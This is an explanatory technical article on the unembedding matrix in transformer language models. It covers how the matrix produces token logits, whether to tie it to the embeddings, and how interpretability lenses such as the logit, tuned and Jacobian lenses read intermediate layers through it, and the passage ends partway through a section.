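# The unembedding matrix (W_U): how a transformer turns its final state into token scores, and what interpretability research reads from it

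## What the unembedding matrix is and how the transformer-circuits framework uses it

The unembedding matrix, written W_U, is the last weight matrix of a transformer language model, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and W_U converts that vector into one score for each word or word fragment that could come next. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. Programmers usually call W_U the language-modelling head, or LM head.

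Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computations a trained network carries out, are particularly interested in W_U because it is linear and its outputs can be read as words. The numbers inside a transformer have no labels, but multiplying them by the matrix W_U gives a score for each word.

### From token to probability

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is the set of all possible tokens. The model looks up each token in the embedding matrix, W_E, which has one column of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's column is its embedding, and the length of the column is the width of the model, d_model.

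The embedding is the first value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Attention heads then move information from earlier positions to the current one, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small networks with a nonlinear step in the middle) transform the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream. After the last layer, the stream at a given position is therefore the sum of the token's embedding, in some models a vector for its position, and everything the heads and MLP layers have added. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) charts which components can pass information to which through the stream, and counts W_U as the "final reader".

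One operation comes before W_U: the final normalization, which brings the vector to a standard size. Call the result h. Then

logits = W_U h

where a logit is the raw score of one token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give W_U one row per vocabulary token and one column per coordinate of the residual stream. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses the transpose. So does the primer that Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) summarize for a university course in *Formulation*, because it treats vectors as rows and multiplies them by matrices on the right. The computation is the same either way, but a row of W_U in one paper can be a column in another. With one row per token,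 the matrix in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 525 million entries, according to Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 entries and, for the 31-billion-parameter model, 1.41 billion parameters in the token table.

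Each row of W_U is one token's unembedding vector, a direction in the residual stream. The token's logit is the dot product of that row with the final state h, so the logit is higher the more closely h points in that direction.

The shape of W_U also limits how the logits can vary. A matrix with d_model columns has a rank of at most d_model, so the 128,256 logits of Llama-3.1-8B can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways. The model cannot set each token's score separately, and a change in the state that raises one logit generally moves many others. Some designs loosen the restriction on outputs. *onóna* (2026), for instance, passes the final state through two vocabulary tables instead of one and mixes the two resulting distributions.

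### A worked example, and why only differences count

Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two, leave normalization out, and let the final state be h = (1, 2).

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 2×1 + 0×2 = 2 | 0.27 |
| dog | (1, 1) | 1×1 + 1×2 = 3 | 0.73 |
| the | (0, −1) | 0×1 − 1×2 = −2 | 0.005 |

The limit on rank applies even here. The three tokens share two dimensions, and for any state, the logit of "cat" is twice the sum of the other two. In this example, 2 = 2 × (3 − 2).

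Adding 10 to every logit gives 12, 13 and 8 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of each softmax fraction by e^10. A logit is therefore meaningful only relative to other logits. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The logit for "dog" is 1 higher than the logit for "cat", so "dog" is e, or about 2.7, times as probable. This difference of 1 is also the dot product of the state with the difference between the two tokens' rows, (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1).

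The interpretability library TransformerLens uses this freedom. Its model class, *HookedTransformer*, has a function that subtracts the average row of W_U from every row. In the example, the average row is (1, 0), so the rows become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The logits become 1, 2 and −3, and the probabilities stay the same. This makes the model easier to interpret, because a component that only raises every logit by the same amount no longer looks important.

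### What the final normalization adds

Real models also apply normalization, which the example left out. LayerNorm, which the Pythia models use, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by a measure of their spread, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which Llama, Qwen and Gemma 4 use, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting the mean.

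Most of the final layer normalization can be folded into W_U. Multiplying coordinate j of the vector by a learned weight has the same effect as multiplying column j of the matrix by it. Subtracting the mean is also linear, because it removes the vector's component along one fixed direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. The folded matrix is W_U diag(γ)(I − 11ᵀ/d), where γ is the vector of learned weights, 1 is the vector of ones and d is the width. The learned bias, multiplied by W_U, only adds a fixed amount to each logit. Xu folds in the weights and the mean subtraction before analysing the matrix, and also removes the shift common to all logits.

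The division cannot be folded into W_U, because the divisor depends on the vector. With RMSNorm and learned weights of one, the state (1, 2) has a root mean square of about 1.58. The logits shrink from 2, 3 and −2 to 1.26, 1.90 and −1.26, and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.73 to 0.64. The tokens keep their order because every coordinate is divided by the same positive number, but the differences between logits shrink by that factor. Elhage and colleagues point out that batch normalization would fold completely, because its mean and variance are fixed after training. With LayerNorm or RMSNorm, the scale changes from text to text, which is a source of error when researchers attribute a prediction to the components that produced it.

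Gemma 4 is an exception to the rule that only softmax follows W_U. According to *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), it first passes each logit x through 30·tanh(x/30), a "softcap" that keeps scores between −30 and 30. The function always increases, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same, but their probabilities change. Logits of 2 and 3 barely change, but logits of 30 and 33 become roughly 22.8 and 24.0, which cuts the odds between those two tokens from about 20 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Adding a constant to all the raw logits now changes the probabilities too, because it moves the logits to a flatter or steeper part of the curve. He and colleagues left the two Gemma 4 models out of a comparison that required scores to be linear in the state.

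### The direct path

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic asked how much of a transformer they could understand by multiplying its weights together. They began with very small models with attention heads but no MLP layers, and left biases and normalization out of their equations.

The smallest model has no layers. It embeds a token and then unembeds it, so the whole model is the product W_U W_E, a table with one column for each current token and one row for each possible next token. If the embedding of "the" in the example above is (1, 2), its column in the table is (2, 3, −2). This means that after "the", "dog" is more likely than "cat", and a second "the" is very unlikely.

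Such a model uses only the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. In the ideal case, each entry of W_U W_E would equal the log probability of the next token given the current one, up to a constant for each column. The model can only approximate this, because W_U W_E has a row and a column for every token but a rank of at most d_model. Despite its name, the unembedding W_U does not undo W_E, because the model has to predict the next token rather than recover the current one.

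The same product appears in every larger transformer as the direct path, the contribution that a token's embedding makes by going straight down the residual stream to W_U. In a larger model it no longer matches the bigram table, because other components predict some of the same statistics. Elhage and colleagues write that the remainder often covers pairs that no general grammatical rule would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

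### One layer of attention and the OV circuit

An attention head does two separable things. It decides how much weight to give each earlier position (and the current one), and it determines what to add to the stream when it attends to a token there. The second part depends on two weight matrices, which multiply together into a single d_model by d_model matrix called W_OV. Let t_i stand for the token at position i, written as a vector with a single 1 in that token's place, and let A_ij be the share of a head's attention that goes from position i to position j. Because the heads add their outputs to the stream, the product of embedding, attention layer and unembedding expands into a sum:

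logits at position i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ over heads and positions j of A_ij (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j

The first term is the direct path. Each attention head adds another term, built around W_U W_OV W_E, which Elhage and colleagues call the head's OV circuit. In this matrix, the column for a source token shows how much each output logit would rise or fall if the head attended fully to that token.

To continue the example, suppose the current token is "the", the direct path gives logits of 2, 3 and −2, and "cat" occurred earlier. Suppose also that W_OV turns the embedding of "cat" into (1, −1), which W_U maps to (2, 0, 1). If the head gives half its attention to the earlier "cat" and adds nothing for the other positions, the logits rise by (1, 0, 0.5) to 3, 3 and −1.5, so "cat" now has the same logit as "dog".

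The attention shares come from a different product, which matches embeddings against embeddings and does not involve W_U. They pass through a separate softmax and are not linear in the tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore run the model once, record the shares and hold them fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

The two halves together describe patterns of three tokens: an earlier source, the current token, and the next token whose score changes. Among the largest entries, the researchers found "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". They could also explain why one head that supports both phrases must also support the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", since its effect on the output depends only on the source token, not on whether the current token is "in" or "at".

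### Testing for copying

Most of the heads in these one-layer models appeared to copy, meaning that attention to a token raised that token's own logit. Checking this by eye is laborious, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues as a summary. An eigenvector of the OV circuit is a weighted combination of tokens that the matrix only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. If that number is real and positive, attention to the combination raises the logits of the same combination, which might consist of plural words or of one word in its various capitalizations. A random matrix should have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. The calculation takes little compute despite the size of the matrix, because the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. For a head of width 64, one can therefore reorder the factors and work with a 64 by 64 matrix.

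By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, and inspecting the large entries supported this result. The researchers warn that positive eigenvalues are not proof of copying. For example, an OV circuit for two tokens with rows (−1, −2) and (4, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet attention to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 4. This is possible because the eigenvectors of such a matrix need not be at right angles. Positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on its own logit. The diagonals for these heads did skew strongly positive, so the finding does not rest on the eigenvalues alone. However, it covers only one small model without MLP layers.

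### Why tokens at both ends help, and where the method stops

If we ignore normalization, we can rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no meaning of its own, and neither does a single entry of W_OV. The rotation cancels in the product W_U W_OV W_E. The rows of this product correspond to output tokens and its columns to source tokens, so each entry measures the effect of one source token on one output token's score.

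Each entry in a head's OV circuit has a meaning, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 there are some 2.5 billion entries, and a large one doesn't necessarily matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a width of 256 and multiplied out its weights. The largest direct-path weight from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers attribute this to compressing millions of token-to-token weights into 256 dimensions, which makes some large by accident. In other cases the largest weights were useful, so they couldn't rely on size alone and had to measure each weight's effect on the model's predictions over a large body of text.

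MLP layers are a more basic obstacle because their middle step is a nonlinear function, commonly GeLU. No fixed matrix describes what they do to every input, so the full path from input token to output token can't be written as a product of fixed matrices. W_U times the last MLP layer's output weights still gives the direct effect of each neuron, or single unit, on every logit, because those weights come after the nonlinear step. But this product doesn't show what activates the neuron, and in deeper models the output of one MLP layer also feeds into the next. Elhage and colleagues regarded their lack of progress on MLP layers as a major weakness, since these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

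Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP layer in their model using 4,096 units that are easier to interpret. This let them again describe the model as fixed weights between tokens, positions, units and logits, joined by the remaining nonlinear steps, but it increased the number of weights from 2.9 million to about 331 million. The transcoder is also not exact, so the part of the MLP's output that it misses has to go through W_U as a separate correction.

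## Tied and untied embeddings

The embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U each hold one vector of length d_model per token, so they can share weights. In a tied model, W_U is the transpose of W_E, while an untied model learns the two separately. W_U scores possible next tokens rather than undoing W_E, although the name "unembedding" makes tying look natural. In an example from the blog post *Why not tie embeddings?*, training rewards a high score for "Shakespeare" after "William", not for "William" again.

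### What tying implies in a model without layers

With tied weights, the zero-layer model's table W_U W_E becomes W_Eᵀ W_E, where each entry is the dot product of two embeddings. Dot products don't depend on order, so the table is symmetric, and "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama".

If the three rows of W_U from the earlier example also serve as embeddings, the logits are:

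| Next token | After "cat" | After "dog" | After "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| dog (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| the (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The diagonal holds each token's score for following itself, which is the squared length of its embedding. If all embeddings have the same length, no other entry in a column can be larger, so no token outscores a repeat of the input. If the lengths differ, a token with a longer embedding can outscore the repeat. The vector for "cat" is long enough to tie with "dog" after "dog", and a slightly longer one would score higher. But "cat" would then beat "dog" after "cat" by an even wider margin.

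The probabilities need not be symmetric, because softmax divides each column by its own total. In the long run, however, such a model would generate each pair of adjacent tokens equally often in both orders, so its text would contain "Obama Barack" as often as "Barack Obama".

Layers remove this restriction. If a layer applied a fixed matrix M to the stream and added the result, the table would become W_Eᵀ(I + M)W_E. M need not be symmetric, so the layer can raise the score of "Obama" after "Barack" without also raising the score of "Barack" after "Obama". The layer's contribution must still outweigh the direct path, which favours repeating the current token.

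Folding the final normalization's learned weights γ into the unembedding gives W_Eᵀ diag(γ), so the effective W_U differs from W_Eᵀ even though the model stores only one table. These weights alone leave the direct path from embedding to token scores symmetric, but dividing by the vector's size breaks the symmetry between tokens whose embeddings differ in size. LayerNorm's mean subtraction generally breaks it too.

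### When one table suits both jobs

Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, distinguish two kinds of similarity between words. Two words are similar as inputs if swapping them leaves the predictions for the rest of the text unchanged, and similar as outputs if they are equally probable in every context. "Full" and "empty" nearly meet both definitions, since either can end "the glass of water is half …", and swapping them hardly changes the prediction that the container is a glass.

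In an optimal model, words that are equally probable in every context must have identical output vectors, as long as the final states span all d_model dimensions. Any difference between the vectors would give the words different logits for some state. For the input vectors of such words, Bertolotti and Cazzola prove only a loose bound on the distance between them, and only for a simplified network with one attention layer.

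Tying therefore suits data in which the two kinds of similarity coincide, which is roughly what linguists call the distributional hypothesis. Otherwise, a single vector has to meet conflicting requirements. Bertolotti and Cazzola give an example in which a parity task has two symbols for zero, one nine times as common as the other. The symbols mean the same thing, so their input vectors should match, but the common one needs a higher logit. A common word and its rare synonym pose the same problem in ordinary text. It is hard to measure how far the hypothesis holds for a real dataset, so developers can't use the theory to decide whether to tie the embeddings.

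### History and current practice

Press and Wolf, and Inan and colleagues, introduced tying in 2017 for recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that tying improved predictions and saved parameters, and that GPT-2, BERT and Gemma use it. In 2020 Chung and colleagues found that untying gave multilingual BERT-type models a small advantage, raising the average score on XTREME, a set of cross-lingual tests, from 62.3 to 62.7. They pretrained the untied model with 269 million parameters and the tied one with 177 million, but pruned the untied model to the same size as the tied one before fine-tuning.

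Tying removes one matrix of vocabulary size times d_model, which matters most in small models. In Pythia-70M, the embedding and unembedding matrices together hold 51 million parameters, or 73% of the total, so tying them would shrink the model by more than a third. In Pythia-2.8B, they hold 257 million, or 9%, and tying would shrink the model by less than 5%.

Most developers' choices fit this arithmetic. Qwen3 ties the embeddings in its models of up to 4 billion parameters and unties them in those with 8 billion or more. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and every size of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, May 2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie. Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 are small, but Gemma 3 goes up to 27 billion parameters.

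### What a shared matrix learns

Lopardo and colleagues asked whether a tied matrix is shaped more by its job of embedding input tokens or its job of scoring output tokens. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B by measuring the cosine similarity between each token's vectors in different matrices. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. They measured it on the raw vectors, then after the best rotation of one matrix onto the other, and then after the best linear map.

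| Matrices compared (OLMo-1B) | Raw | After rotation | After linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |

The tied matrix resembles the untied model's output matrix much more than its input matrix. Qwen3 shows the same pattern on another measure, nearest-neighbour overlap. The tied matrix of the 4-billion-parameter model shares 71% of its nearest neighbours with the output matrix of the untied 8-billion-parameter model, and 37% with the input matrix. The difference is smaller between the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and the untied Pythia-2.8B, where the overlap is 41% with the output matrix and 37% with the input matrix.

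*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) found that a token's vectors in W_E and W_U are largely orthogonal in several untied models. Their raw cosines are therefore close to zero, but the two matrices can still be related. Suppose that a single rotation turned every vector in W_E by 90 degrees to give W_U. Each token's two vectors would have a cosine of zero, yet every token would keep the same neighbours. Raw cosines mean very little between separately trained models, because each training run produces its own orientation, but within one model they show whether the direct path favours repeating a token. In the models Guha studied, the near-zero cosines mean that the direct path gives repeats little help.

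With a width of 2,048 and 50,000 tokens, the best linear map between two random matrices would reach a cosine of about 0.2. The aligned cosine of 0.574 between OLMo's untied input and output matrices is well above that baseline, but far from a match. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, avoided alignment by comparing the distances between words within each matrix. In the untied Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B, the distances in the input and output matrices correlated only weakly. The correlation peaked about 15% of the way through training and was stronger for frequent words.

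Lopardo and colleagues attribute the bias towards the output to the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. At every position, the loss pulls the correct token's output vector towards the final state h and pushes all the others away in proportion to their probabilities. If the correct next token in the first worked example is "cat", which had a probability of 0.27, the pull on its row is 0.73 times h, and the pushes on the rows of "dog" and "the" are 0.73 and 0.005 times h. On the input side, only tokens that occur in the batch receive a gradient, and that gradient must first pass back through every layer.

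When the researchers trained a tied OLMo-1B, the output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient norm over the first 1,000 steps. They then multiplied the input gradients by five to try to shift the balance. After 10,000 steps, similarity to an untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to an untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but very small. If the input side starts with 30% of the signal, multiplying it by five should raise its share to about two thirds, yet the matrix still resembled an output matrix more than an input matrix. Gradient size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for this resemblance.

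The change brought no consistent practical gain either. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 35.7 to 36.6 on WikiText-2, and results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

Lopardo and colleagues also argue that tying hurts the early layers. They used a tuned lens, which fits a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. At the input layer, its predictions differed from the final output by 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the untied one. They acknowledge that later layers may make up for this. Each comparison uses only one training run per model, and the two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the data. The Qwen3 models also differ in size.

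### Does untying improve predictions?

In small models, recent evidence slightly favours tying. The *onóna* paper, on the design with two vocabulary tables, includes ordinary untied models as controls. At 142 million parameters, the untied model's final loss was 0.009 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) higher than the average of two tied runs, although it had 39 million extra parameters. The two tied runs differed by 0.008, so this gap alone could be chance. But the tied model also had the lower loss in a separate comparison at the same size, by 0.006, and in one at 330 million parameters, by 0.003. The paper also cites a 400-million-parameter experiment by Batley and Saha in which the fully untied model did worse than the tied one.

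*onóna* adds a second table but keeps both tied to the input, where the model uses their average. At 142 million parameters, the second table lowered the loss by 0.007 nats when used only at the input, raised it by 0.007 when used only at the output, and lowered it by 0.020 when used at both. Across four architectures and three sizes, the design beat a single tied table in 11 of 12 comparisons. Extra capacity in the vocabulary tables seems to help more when the input and output share it. It may still not be the best use of parameters, since at 330 million parameters, a model of similar size with one tied table and four more layers did better.

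None of these experiments compares matched tied and untied models with several billion parameters. The case for untying large models rests on the small share of parameters it adds, the mismatch that Lopardo and colleagues describe, and the fact that most developers do it.

### How W_U forms during training

The output matrix changes faster than the input matrix during training. In Lopardo and colleagues' untied OLMo-1B, the cosine similarity between a token's output vector and its random initial value had fallen to 0.56 by step 20,000, compared with 0.87 for input vectors.

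*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses one shared set of directions to describe all the rows of W_U at 32 training checkpoints. In three Pythia models, the matrix reorganized most between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of training). Word categories such as animals became recognizable from the rows at about the same time. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, a simple classifier could detect all 35 categories tested.

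Even so, W_U lags behind the states it reads during training. He and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which the verb must be plural. By step 512, a linear probe (a classifier trained directly on the final states) separated singular from plural subjects almost perfectly. The model's own W_U still chose between "is" and "are" at chance level, and no W_U from another intermediate checkpoint did better. A later matrix did help on general text. In Pythia-1B, applying the W_U from step 1,000 to states from step 256 cut the loss by 1.50 nats.

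W_U changes during training, which affects claims about when a model acquires an ability. If the correct token's logit rises between two checkpoints, the final state, W_U, or both may have changed. In models of 31 million parameters, raising only W_U's learning rate made the matrix develop earlier and sooner closed the gap between what a probe could read from the state and what the model output. Final losses stayed within 0.06 nats of each other. The experiment used only one run per setting. W_U also holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, so the effect may be smaller in large models.

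### Reading a tied model

Tying also changes the result of applying W_U to the early layers. Before the first layer of a tied model, W_U scores the current token's embedding against the embedding matrix it came from, so the top-scoring token tends to be the input token. This score is the diagonal entry in the table above, and it doesn't mean that the model predicts a repetition. In an untied model, applying W_U at the same point gives the direct path's prediction of the next token.

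Elhage and colleagues analysed the embeddings and unembeddings of their models together and found some dimensions that both used and others that only one used. An untied model can therefore represent the current token separately from a prediction of the same token. In a tied model, the embedding of "cat" and the push towards predicting "cat" lie along the same direction, apart from the effect of normalization. Even halfway through the model, a high score for "cat" could reflect either the current token or a prediction of the next one.

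Tied embedding tables also often differ from untied ones in how their vectors are spread. Guha measured the cosines between different tokens' embeddings, and their mean plus two standard deviations was 0.21 for the tied Qwen3-4B and 0.06 for the untied Qwen3-8B. Nearly all the models above 0.2 were tied, though tied models also tend to be smaller, and the tied Gemma 3 27B scored only 0.07. When the mean cosine is well above zero, as in many of these models, the vectors share a large common component. Subtracting the average vector is harmless in W_U but would change the model's input if applied to W_E.

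## The logit lens and its successors: reading intermediate layers through W_U

A transformer applies W_U only once, after its last layer. But the residual stream has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can multiply any earlier state by the same matrix and get a score for every token. This is the logit lens. For the state h_ℓ after layer ℓ,

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's final normalization. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

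To continue the cat and dog example, again without normalization, suppose the state partway through the model is (1.5, 0.5). The rows for "cat", "dog" and "the" give logits of 3, 2 and −0.5, so the lens's top token is "cat", with a probability of 0.72. A later layer adds (−0.5, 1.5), which changes the state to (1, 2) and the logits to 2, 3 and −2, so the model's final prediction is "dog".

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and about 1.6 billion parameters. Early layers gave either nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's eventual answer was usually among the top candidates, and later layers refined their ranking. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the lens gave "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive".

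GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the lens decodes the state before the first layer as the input token. After one layer, the decoded tokens already looked more like the output than the input. Some information about the input survived, since input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. The model could also copy the rare word "plasma" from earlier in a text, though the word ranked first only in the last few layers. nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of what a state contains.

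A reading of "cat" at an intermediate layer shows what the model would output if it stopped there. Researchers usually also want to infer what the layer represents. That inference assumes that the layer uses the same coordinates as the final state, that the top token describes what the layer represents, and that the reading reflects the state rather than the lens.

### Do earlier layers use the final layer's coordinates?

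The architecture doesn't require intermediate layers to use the same coordinates as the final layer. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while each layer rotated the vectors it received. Suppose the intermediate layer in the example stored its two coordinates in the opposite order, as (0.5, 1.5), and the next layer swapped them back. The model's output would be the same, but the lens would give logits of 1, 2 and −1.5, so the top token would be "dog" instead of "cat".

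nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 mostly keeps the same coordinates. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so leaving the stream alone is easy to learn. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over one big one.

The logit lens works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Its predictions, averaged over many texts, differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

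The tuned lens corrects the intermediate state before applying W_U. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues fit a matrix A and a vector b so that replacing h_ℓ with A h_ℓ + b makes the lens's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible. They leave W_U unchanged. If a layer had swapped its coordinates, as above, the fitted A would swap them back. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family they tried.

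But a lens trained to match the final output can miss the steps that lead to it. Suppose the later layer in the example adds (−0.5, 1.5) to every state it receives. The tuned lens can learn that vector as b, and will then give "dog" at the intermediate layer, even though applying W_U directly to the state there gives "cat" the higher score.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, base the correction on cause and effect instead. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final state per small change in one coordinate of the intermediate state. The researchers, at Anthropic, compute it for each position t in a text and for every position t′ from t onwards, then average over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

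J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, it leaves the state unchanged and the formula becomes the logit lens. This happens in the example if the later layer adds the same vector to every state and we consider only the current position, because a small change in the state then reaches the output unaltered. In that case, the Jacobian lens gives "cat". Because the average includes later positions, a word can also score highly when the model is likely to use it later in the text. Averaging over many texts captures a state's general tendency to produce a word, rather than its effect in one context.

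In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", before its output shifted to the next piece of the sentence in the last layers.

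Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered the step most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including questions that require two facts, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on identifying an unnamed planet, Mars, the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but it gave fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through.

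The order was nearly reversed for predicting the next token. The tuned lens was best, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The researchers consider the Jacobian lens's poor prediction an advantage, because they want to see the computation rather than its result. They still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

In roughly the first third of the layers, all three lenses gave mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing that words could express or whether the lens fails to read what is there. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It shows that if the states followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would be the slope of the best linear prediction of present and future final states. Real states are not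 Gaussian, and the later layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both causes grew with distance from the final layer, so the approximation is worst in the early layers, where the readings make least sense, though this doesn't show that a better lens would find anything there.

The averaging can be improved. Yan and colleagues got better readings using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that sorts each layer's states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each cluster.

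An independent test on GPT-2 small and medium favoured the logit lens over the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token worse at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Refitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference in the small model. Gurnee and colleagues also reported poor next-token prediction for Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens further ahead, which is harder to explain because its average is supposed to capture them. However, the test did not look for unstated intermediate steps, which are the main reason to use the Jacobian lens.

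Experiments that tested for them on other open models gave more favourable results. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic commissioned from Dehaene, Naccache and other experts, includes a replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on only 25 texts. Nanda attributes most of the improvement over the logit lens to including later tokens.

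*J-Space* (2026) tests a version of the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spiders" was the Jacobian lens's top token at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the Jacobian lens found more suppressed tokens than the logit lens at every depth in Minerva-7B, but the largest gap was only 25 to 21.

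### Does the top token name what the layer represents?

The best evidence that the lens can reveal a model's unstated intermediate steps comes from interventions. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues measured a state's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped them, and left the rest of the state unchanged. Sonnet 4.5's answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time.

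Even so, a model may not use the word that the lens finds. When Sonnet 4.5 processed Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the researchers asked it to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

A state can contain information even when the lens shows no word for it. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires keeping track of their length, yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens as it did this. They appeared once the researchers asked how long the line was. Combinations of up to about 25 token directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the states, so such a list of words leaves out most of what a state contains. Some of it may also lie in directions that W_U barely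 amplifies.

The vocabulary further limits what the lens can show. The lens has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also built directions for about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens, by averaging the model's states just before each word. In one test, these directions recovered the whole word "photosynthesis".

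A token can also have several meanings. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B, but the same row of W_U also serves for the insect sense of "bug". In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He and colleagues split each row into parts that it shares with other rows:

row of a token = average row + weighted sum of features + remainder

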